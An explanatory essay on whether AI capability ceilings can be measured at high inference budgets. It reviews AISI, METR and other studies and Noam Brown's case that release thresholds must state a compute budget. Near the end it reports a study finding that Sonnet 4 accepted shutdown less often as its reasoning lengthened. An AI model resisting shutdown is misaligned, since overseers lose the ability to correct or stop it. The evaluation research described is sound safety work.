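# Whether the capability ceiling of AI models can be measured at very high inference budgets, and what release thresholds mean when the budget is not stated

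## What it means to ask how capable a model is at a given budget

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Making the model (training) takes computation, and so does using it. Researchers call the computation spent on use inference compute, or test-time compute. For years, models used little of it. According to *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown's slides for a Stanford lecture, a question to ChatGPT cost less than a cent before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI's o1 ran for seconds at a time and its successor o3 for minutes, and software built around current models keeps them running for days or weeks.

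That growth has made test scores harder to interpret. Testers have to stop the model at some point, so they set an inference budget, which is a cap on the inference compute for one attempt. An attempt, from the first prompt to the last action, is called a trajectory. If a trajectory reaches the cap without a right answer, the task may have been beyond the model, or the model may have needed more compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a tight cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. The cap matters a lot in such tests because developers rely on them when deciding what to release, and an attacker with enough money can exceed the tester's cap.

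### Tokens, turns, money and time

A budget needs a unit, and all four in common use have something wrong with them.

Tokens come closest to measuring the computation itself, but it matters which ones count. An agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) rereads its whole history at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 more steps processes about ten million tokens, though it may write only a few tens of thousands. For an agent, a cap on total tokens is therefore much tighter than the same cap on output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens together, and exclude those of a separate model that acts as judge. But their paper is inconsistent about the customary limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, giving it as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another.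 Equal token counts can also involve different amounts of computation, since a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

A turn is one call to the model plus whatever action follows. Turns are easy to count but vary widely in size. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that the usual limit of 250 turns comes to about 16 million tokens, but that figure would not hold for other models and other software. The security firm Irregular, AISI's partner on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, capped its runs at 1,000 turns, and the average cost of a run ranged from under a dollar on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

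Clock time depends on server speed and doesn't account for how many copies of a model run in parallel. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, which draws on an interview with Brown, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and they used about 130 billion tokens. A single agent running for 88 hours would have the same clock time.

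Attackers and customers plan in money, and stating budgets in money allows different models to be compared on the same scale. But prices fall, and Brown's slides suggest that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At that rate, a finding such as "harmless below $10,000" would be out of date within months.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The same budget can produce different results depending on how the tester divides it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial from parallel use. In serial use, the tester runs one long trajectory in which each step builds on the last and the agent can notice a mistake and go back. In parallel use, the tester runs several shorter trajectories in the hope that one succeeds. Shurui Liu's notes on a lecture by Brown, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, describe this as a choice between depth and breadth. Depth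 is slow because each step must wait for the previous one to end, while breadth is quick but the attempts may all repeat the same error.

The usual measure for parallel attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This calculation can be wrong if the 5% is an average over tasks. A model that scores 5% on a test might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case allowing 50 attempts per task would raise its expected score to 92%. But if it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its score would stay at 5%.

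pass@k also presumes that somebody can recognise the attempt that worked. A thief with fifty keys can. Someone holding fifty different diagnoses needs another way to choose, and taking the most common answer is a cheap one that soon runs out. Brown's slides give the example of Minerva, a mathematics model that rose from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark called MATH by majority vote; the method flattens out before 100 samples. Liu gives two reasons: the samples resemble one another, and the right answer need not be the most common one.

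How much of a budget a model can use depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and may combine several calls or copies. Long runs often break down because of memory, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and the history of a long run exceeds that limit. In context compaction, the model summarizes its earlier work and the scaffold replaces the original with the summary, so the run can continue. In the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, the smallest context window was 200,000 tokens, compaction began at 130,000, and the budget caps were 5 to 30 million tokens.

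They also let the model submit up to 999 answers in one trajectory, under two conditions. With oracle feedback, the model learned whether each answer was correct. Without it, the model learned only that the answer had been saved. Which condition is more realistic depends on the task, since an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, but a forecaster may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. AISI observes that extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, mathematics and cyber tasks.

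### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it was allowed. McFadyen and colleagues read theirs off long runs, without a separate run for each budget. For trajectory i, let s_i be the score it finally earns and κ_i the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The curve at budget t is the average over N trajectories:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

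where 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 once the trajectory has reached its score and 0 before. A curve built this way can never fall, because a right answer counts even if the model later drops it. When the authors took the runs without feedback and scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates went down on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. So the curve is a little generous to a user who has no way of telling which answer was the good one.

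The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Each of those gains costs twice as much as the one before, so a curve can show no plateau and still have steeply diminishing returns.

A plateau is the part of the curve where more compute adds almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues fix "almost nothing" by looking at the last doubling before the cap: if the score is growing by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, the curve has levelled off. That works out at 0.3 points over the doubling, which is a fine line for the amount of data. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes in 500 turn a plateau into continued growth. On FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, they had 12 tasks,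 and there a single late success in 60 does it. (They offer the cut-off as a descriptive convention, and it should be read as one.)

A score taken while performance is still rising with budget is budget-censored, meaning it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve can also understate capability, because a turn cap, a timeout or poor memory handling can stop scores from rising when a better set-up would raise them.

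### Three things called a ceiling

People who ask about a model's ceiling may mean the level at which its performance plateaus with a particular scaffold, set of tools and method of checking answers. An evaluator with enough money can measure that level, but it changes with the set-up. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4 levelled off before the five-million-token cap without feedback, but was still improving at the cap with oracle feedback.

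People who ask how capable a model is at a given budget may mean the best result that a given spender could buy. Somebody with $10,000 can choose the scaffold and decide how to split the money between long runs and many runs, so the result depends on the spender's skill as well as the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out early on, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), that inference scaling lets richer users buy better answers, whereas everybody used to get the same assistant for a dollar a day. This is the relevant measure for security, since every attacker has a particular amount to spend.

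Or they may mean the best result under any set-up, with no limit on spending. In a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown observed that a model can solve sudoku by filling the grid at random, checking it against the rules, and starting again if it fails. With enough time, any model can solve any puzzle this way. By that standard, a very weak model and a very strong one have the same perfect ceiling on sudoku and differ only in the cost of reaching it. Where answers can't be checked at low cost, no experiment can establish the ceiling, because someone may later write a better scaffold. A capability ceiling is therefore always relative to a scaffold and a way of checking answers, and it is of little practical use unless the cost of reaching it is stated.

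### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own safety framework, such as a "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", requires safeguards, restricted access or delay. Before a release, evaluators test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it without these measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews between successive stages of development and says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

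The budget matters because a test can show that a model has crossed a threshold far more easily than it can show that the model hasn't. A model that does something dangerous on a small budget can also do it on a large one, but failure on a small budget doesn't rule out success on a larger one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with fifty million, which could be enough to put it over a threshold.

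(Some laws use a threshold of another sort, set in training compute. The EU AI Act draws its line at 10^25 FLOP, that is, elementary arithmetic operations. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrives at much the same exchange rate but concludes that it does not completely break such thresholds.)

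### Brown's argument

Before joining OpenAI, Noam Brown built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University that got much of their strength from the computation they did while choosing each move. He gave a workshop talk, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), on 26 April 2026 and published an essay making the argument to a wider audience on 8 June. His later conference abstract, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, gives the central claim that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety.

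He has a stake in how models are compared. He told No Priors that he wrote the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in the usual table of scores, and the remedy he proposes, comparison at equal compute, makes the newer model look better. But his criticism of safety tests also applies to his own employer's tests. AISI and Irregular, which have no such model to sell, had warned in March that testing with modest budgets understates what models can do in cyber tasks.

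The argument comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Scores rise with inference compute. In Brown's telling a model can do a lot more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. He doesn't claim this for every task: a model that cannot recall when Abraham Lincoln was born will not recall it after a week. Flat curves on the tasks that matter for safety would refute the premise, provided that the set-up gave the model a fair chance to use the compute. A forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, raises a subtler difficulty. People also take longer over bigger jobs, so a curve that rises over a mixed set of tasks may show only that big tasks use more tokens. AISI's data fit this reading, since the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. To show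 that extra compute does more than that, success on the same task would have to keep rising well past the amount of work the task requires. Still, on either reading a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

2. The plateau lies far out, or may not exist. Brown says that GPT-3 levelled off almost at once, whereas a well-scaffolded current model can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. Curves that flatten at a budget evaluators can afford, and stay flat when somebody improves the scaffold, would count against him. The evidence is mixed so far. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau between 10 and 100 million tokens. MIRI reports one in every release period it examined, and AISI itself mentions results from METR, a research group that measures how long a task models can complete, suggesting that the gains may not continue for all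 software tasks. The words "may not exist" are beyond any finite experiment, so the part worth testing is the distance.

3. Stronger models gain more from extra compute. GPT-3 with $10 million could do little that it couldn't do with $10, on Brown's account, and today's models can do a great deal more. If old and new models ran along parallel curves, with the same gap at every budget, the premise would be false. It would also be false if the older model caught up as the money grew. Brown's own favourite comparison is weaker support than it looks, because GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4, as he describes it, is that it needs less computation for its results. That moves the curve to the left. It need not make it steeper. MIRI finds that the pattern depends on difficulty, with larger models getting more out of each token on hard, long tasks and smaller ones on easier tasks.

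4. Evaluators cannot do enough runs at the budget of a state. Brown's slides put typical safety tests below $100, against the $10 million that a state could easily spend. The calendar is as tight as the money. To be sure what a model does in a month of work, one has to run it for a month, extra machines do not shorten a serial run, and developers bring out new models every two or three months. A cheaper way to the same knowledge would undo this premise. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends testing where estimates are already precise enough, which saves on repeats but does nothing to shorten the single long run. A reliable projection from small budgets to large ones would do more, and Brown himself thinks one may be possible. There is also the point that showing a model can do a dangerous thing may take one verified success, while showing that it can't takes many failures.

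5. So the ceiling is unknown, and thresholds should state a budget. "Nobody actually knows what the ceiling of capabilities are," Brown said on the podcast. To prove him wrong, somebody would have to run a current model to its plateau under several good scaffolds before its successor came out. The advice about thresholds would lose its point if a model came out on the same side of the line at $100 and at the largest sum an attacker would plausibly spend, or if the frameworks already named their budgets. (Brown grants that some do better than others.)

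He recommends that developers publish scores as curves against tokens, cost or time, or at least fix a budget and state it. Safety evaluators should extrapolate from the budgets they can afford to those an attacker could afford, and preparedness frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use. He also thinks very expensive runs show what models will do cheaply a year later, which gives time to prepare. He declines to say whether developers should release models they have tested only at low budgets.

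The conclusion combines two claims that need different amounts of support. The claim that nobody knows the ceiling depends on the plateau being out of reach, which is the hardest premise to establish. The claim that a threshold needs a stated budget requires only that capability still rises somewhere between what the tester spent and what an attacker would spend. A plateau at $50,000 would refute Brown's remark about the ceiling, but a $100 safety test would be as uninformative as before.

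## Experiments that raise the budget on fixed sets of tasks

Brown's first two premises are that scores rise with inference compute and that they plateau only at very high budgets. Both can be tested directly by raising the budget cap on a fixed set of tasks and checking whether the model solves more of them. AISI ran two large experiments of this kind in the first half of 2026. Its results mostly support Brown's premises on cyber tasks and are mixed on other tasks. Smaller experiments by other groups found cases where extra compute made no difference or made answers worse.

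### Fifty million tokens on cyber tasks

In March, AISI and Irregular each let models work on a subset of its private hacking exercises for much longer than testers usually allow. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million total tokens, and Irregular capped it at 1,000 turns. Both used some form of context compaction. Some of the models dated from before November 2025 and others from that month.

Testers had kept caps low because, according to AISI, earlier agents lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so they mostly still failed when given a bigger budget. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Success grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

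That 8% is probably a handful of tasks. AISI doesn't give the size of the subset, but the version of the suite that McFadyen and colleagues later used has 71 tasks, and 8% of 71 is about six. Chance also affects which tasks end up in the group. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts and the tester makes ten, there will usually be one success or none, and a single success may come early or late in its run. AISI concedes that it had too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely and that its curves and plateaus could shift with more data. It also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and it didn't compare longer runs with fresh starts. Five new attempts of 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million and might have solved the same tasks.

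Still, one verified solution is enough to show that a model can do a task. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded that the models could not do those tasks.

### Seven benchmarks under one set of rules

The June study by McFadyen and colleagues extended the test to other fields. Its main experiment ran three successive releases from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and TerminalBench. In TerminalBench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 trajectories.

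They added older AISI data on two cyber tests: the 71 exercises, capped at 50 million tokens, and a single simulated attack on a corporate network, capped at 100 million. The added data brought the number of models to 12, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on all seven tests.

The scaffold was a very simple loop known as ReAct, in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. The agent had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The authors kept the setup simple because they wanted a lower bound that others could reproduce, rather than the best score that clever engineering could get.

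For the five main benchmarks, they compared the score at the top of the usual published budget with the score at their own cap. The ± figures appear to be the spread across the six models. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
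|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | +11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64K | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | +8.3 ± 7.5 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | +1.3 ± 1.4 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16K | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 | +0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |

For the two large gains, the spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models gained a great deal and others very little. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to 1.4 problems. The problems also come from the public part of the benchmark and may be in newer models' training data.

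The gains also come from very different budget increases, 625-fold on HealthBench and only 37% on TerminalBench. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rise almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, though this estimate is rough because the TerminalBench budget range is so short. This resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper, which describes TerminalBench as having "little headroom" beyond usual budgets but reports that all six models are still improving when they reach the cap.

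The paper counts a model as having levelled off when its score grows by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens on the 71 cyber exercises, while all six models tested on HealthBench had done so within the usual 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and most of the later ones were still improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern. Brown's second premise therefore holds for the cyber exercises at the budgets tested so far, and fails for HealthBench under this set-up.

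### Why AISI's blog has 25% where the paper has one point

AISI's blog summary gives a much larger figure for the same software tests, with extra compute raising performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures differ mainly because they start at different token budgets. The blog figure covers an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper's figures start at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point most of the improvement has occurred.

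For TerminalBench, the blog's starting point is closer to what a public test allows. The benchmark's organisers limit clock time rather than tokens, and the limit varies by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues got their figure of 7.3 million tokens by measuring how many their own agents had used after 3.3 hours, but most tasks have a far shorter limit. The low end of their range, 932,000 tokens, is a better guide to the typical task. Budgets for SWE-Bench Pro also vary widely, since some testers stop at 50 turns (about 473,000 tokens) and others at 250 (about 16 million). The "usual budget" is partly guesswork, because McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked for these benchmarks.

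AISI doesn't say whether its 25% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score, but its result for Humanity's Last Exam suggests a proportion. The blog gives a gain of about 22% on that test going up to 5 million tokens, but the average curve in the paper rises by only 12 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Unless AISI was describing only its strongest models, the 22% must be a proportion. If the 25% for software is also a proportion, it comes to about 13 points, because the final scores average around 66%.

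*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a report by the news site The Decoder, gives the 25% figure with its 1-million-token baseline but leaves out the paper's smaller figures. Published SWE-Bench Pro scores are too low by only about a third of a point for a tester who already allows 250 turns, but a reader of the report could easily conclude that they are a quarter too low.

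### What counts as a solution

All these curves are based on the best answer in each run, and most of them drop when only the first or last answer counts. SWE-Bench Pro is the exception, because models that reach a correct repair there tend to keep it. On the other benchmarks, the drop matters less if a user could pick out the good answer afterwards. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model picked the answer and recovered much of the drop on some benchmarks.

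Allowing several submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. The best answer in a run beat the first by an average of 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Oracle feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with it, 12.7 without). On the other three benchmarks, oracle feedback showed no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

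The 25.2 points are hard to translate into a practical benefit for users, because someone with a hard chemistry question has no examiner to mark hundreds of guesses. The multiple-choice questions were removed so that a model could not simply work through the options, but the condition still measures what a model can do with a perfect checker, which does not exist for most expert questions. A hacking exercise has a built-in checker, because the agent must find a hidden string and it is clear whether it has found it.

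### Runs that end before the budget does

Runs with a cap of 10 million tokens often ended before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early when a second model judged that three or more submissions in a row gave the same answer. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench run, 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, about a third, used up the tokens.

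On HealthBench, the models usually stopped producing different answers after a few attempts, and the software then ended the run, so the flat curve does not show what 10 million tokens of work would achieve. A scaffold that pushed the agent to try a new approach might have improved the results within the same budget, but the experiment can't show by how much.

Agents also stop on their own before using up their budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap tools that work at scale, with a limit of 5 million tokens each. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared itself finished. One agent concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, submitted 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. A larger budget would not have helped that agent, though some others improved substantially when the researchers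 removed the limit.

The strongest evidence against AISI's picture on software comes from METR, which usually measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic found that the scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers did not get more out of a model than METR's own simple ones. When he repeatedly resampled the data, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct loop in about half of the samples (50.7%), and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

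Jurkovic then noticed that the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not levelled off at its cap of 8 million tokens. By the reasoning in AISI's studies, that score was a lower bound, and a higher cap should have raised it. He raised the cap to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

Jurkovic himself suggested a possible reason. His agents could see how many tokens they had left, and an agent that is running short may hurry to submit before the end. A curve would then rise just before any cap. A rising curve is therefore weaker evidence of hidden capability than it looks, at least when the agent knows its budget. The surest check is to raise the cap and run the test again, as Jurkovic did.

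His result, however, covers only one model in one scaffold over a fourfold budget increase, and he calls the second measurement preliminary. In one run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thinks prompting agents not to give up early would improve their results moderately. McFadyen and colleagues prompted their agents to reconsider after each answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

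### One deep run or ten shallow ones

Testers have to choose how to divide an inference budget as well as how large to make it. McFadyen and colleagues reused their trajectories to compare one run with the whole budget against ten runs with a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run at the cap | Ten runs, same total | Budget above which ten runs do better |
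|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the last three, an agent has to build something up over many steps, and a tenth of a modest budget runs out before it gets anywhere. Ten runs catch up only near the cap. On the two question-and-answer tests a complete attempt is short, so fresh starts pay off almost at once. (Newer models gain less from fresh starts on all five.)

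The large advantages in the top two rows probably overstate the case for breadth. In those rows, the rule against repeated answers stops most single runs long before they use up their tokens, whereas ten runs get ten chances to use them. HealthBench's marking is also noisy. A cheap model graded the answers, and its errors, measured against the marks of two stronger models, had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. The paper argues that the errors cancel because they go equally often in both directions. That is true of an average, but the score for ten runs depends on the best of them, and the best of several noisy marks is too high more often than too low. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, as the cheap grader passed only one wrong answer out of 2,186.

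The comparison leaves out both cyber tests, even though they show the steepest gains from larger budgets. Nobody has yet published whether AISI's late solutions needed a single run of 50 million tokens.

The distinction between one long attempt and many short ones depends partly on how the attempts are packaged. joelbkr observes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt's performance typically flattens out when plotted against the logarithm of time. But a scaffold can combine many short attempts into what looks like one long one. The distinction matters for the ceiling only if a long attempt can achieve something that many short ones couldn't.

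*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) puts this to the test on open-ended problems, where solutions are better or worse and not simply right or wrong. It measures progress in Elo, the rating system from chess, which converts the odds of winning a comparison into a difference in points. Independent attempts have a known growth rate on this scale. Suppose one contestant submits the best of k attempts and another the best of m, all from the same model. Each of the k + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so

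P(best of k wins) = k / (k + m)

The odds are k to m, and the rating gap is 400 · log₁₀(k/m). Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore adds about 120 points, no matter how many attempts came before. An agent that learns from its own work should gain points faster than this. But on four benchmarks, after Claude Code and Codex had compacted their context a few times, they gained points no faster than this, and often more slowly.

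This need not conflict with the advantage that McFadyen and colleagues found for depth on software and mathematics, since their runs were short by this standard. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step and rereads the whole history every time, it uses about 8.5 million tokens before the history first reaches 130,000, when their scaffold compacted it. A run of 10 million tokens would then include one compaction, or perhaps two. On the same assumption, a cyber run of 50 million would include five or six, by which point continuing may be no better than starting a new run.

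Loss of memory may not be the only cause. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports little evidence so far that existing serial methods solve problems that parallel attempts could not. It proposes that a model revising its own answer keeps returning to the same locally attractive solutions. Mixing models within a run let the process escape these solutions and raised the share of correct answers to 3.3 percentage points above that of parallel attempts. The gain is small, but it came from changing the method, so the scaffold caused at least part of the earlier plateau.

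*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the most pessimistic of these studies, tested ten leading models on a mixed set of agent tasks. Performance reached a plateau as runs got longer, and additional runs produced correct answers that the models then failed to choose. The plateau may largely reflect limited memory, because the study left out the kind of history compression that allowed AISI's agents to keep going.

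### When longer reasoning hurts

Other experiments vary the length of the reasoning a model writes before giving a single answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks designed to make longer reasoning reduce accuracy. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Opus 4 answered nearly all of these correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When the distraction was snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning.

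In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study are the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Some of the largest declines come from the weaker of the study's two designs. In the stronger design, the researchers told the model how much to reason. In the weaker one, they let the model set the length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek's R1 dropped from 70% to 30% in the weaker design but showed no such fall in the stronger one. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the length results from the error rather than causing it. Results on logic puzzles also differed between the designs. Opus 4 got steadily worse with length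 when it set the length itself, but when the researchers set it, Opus 4 first improved, then declined, then recovered.

The budgets in these experiments were also much smaller than AISI's, at no more than about 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the models date from 2025. Performance on standard arithmetic tests did not decline. Even a real decline would not lower a model's ceiling, because a user who knows about it can ask for a short answer, or for many short answers, though a careless user would get worse results. AISI's curves could not show such a decline because they plot the best answer so far.

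Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would mind being switched off. As reasoning lengthened, the share of answers in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4 accepted this fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Trends on most other safety questions were flat or noisy. The budget can therefore sometimes change a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, and a test of inclinations at short reasoning lengths could miss that change.

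Extra compute should help least with plain factual recall, such as Brown's example of Lincoln's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. More reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy and often produced more false statements, largely because the models attempted more questions they would otherwise have declined. Some also invented details to support an early mistake and became more confident in it.

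The paper's theoretical explanation is that reasoning only reworks what is already in the model, so it can't add a fact that training didn't put there. This is correct, but it only sets an upper limit and doesn't show that a model reaches that limit quickly. A mathematician working without reference books is also limited to what they already know, yet can prove more in a week than in a minute. The extra time helps because theorems can be derived from that knowledge, whereas a fact such as someone's birthday can't be.

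### Where the agent can check its own work

AISI's explanation for the whole pattern, that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, fits the cyber exercises and TerminalBench well. It also fits HealthBench and factual recall, where the model has little to check its answers against. (McFadyen and colleagues caution that HealthBench may also be flat because of its grader or their scaffold.)

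Two benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Humanity's Last Exam gained 8.3 points without tools or feedback, perhaps because some of its answers can be derived a second way and compared. SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain, because its agents can run code as often as they like but gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens. Its score depends on tests that the agent never sees, so an agent can pass every check it has thought of and have no reason to continue, even though its solution fails. Telling agents that their answer was wrong helped on this benchmark, which supports this explanation. Checking seems to be useful to the extent that the agent's checks agree with whatever decides success.

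In a break-in, the agreement is close to perfect because the attempt either gains access or fails. None of the seven benchmarks covers help with biological or chemical weapons, the other main subject of developers' threshold tests. The deciding check in that field is a laboratory experiment, which a model answering questions cannot perform but a person following its advice can. HealthBench's early plateau is therefore poor evidence that a low cap is safe there.

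## How older and newer models differ in what extra compute buys

Brown's third premise is that a stronger model gains more from extra compute than a weaker one. If that is right, a test with a fixed low budget understates each new model's capability by more than it understated the last one's, and so also understates the pace of progress. The evidence for the premise is good on cyber tasks, fair on mathematics and terminal work, and missing on question-and-answer tests. It is also hard to interpret, because a newer model can beat an older one in several ways, and only some of them involve making better use of a large budget.

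### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all. They require success in at least two independent attempts, so that a single lucky run doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

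The regressions for each benchmark use release date as a predictor, rescaled so that the oldest model is 0 and the newest is 1, and control for task difficulty. Each release-date coefficient estimates the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The efficiency coefficients are in powers of ten, so −0.599 for the cyber exercises means that the newest model needs about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25).

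| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens needed, as a share of the oldest model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber exercises | +48.8 | +21.8 | 25% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | 68% (not significant) |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | 107% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9 (not significant) | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 81% |

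(The cyber row covers ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The other rows cover six, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.)

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress comes mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. That conclusion fits these counts, but the fourfold reduction in tokens on the cyber exercises is also large, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

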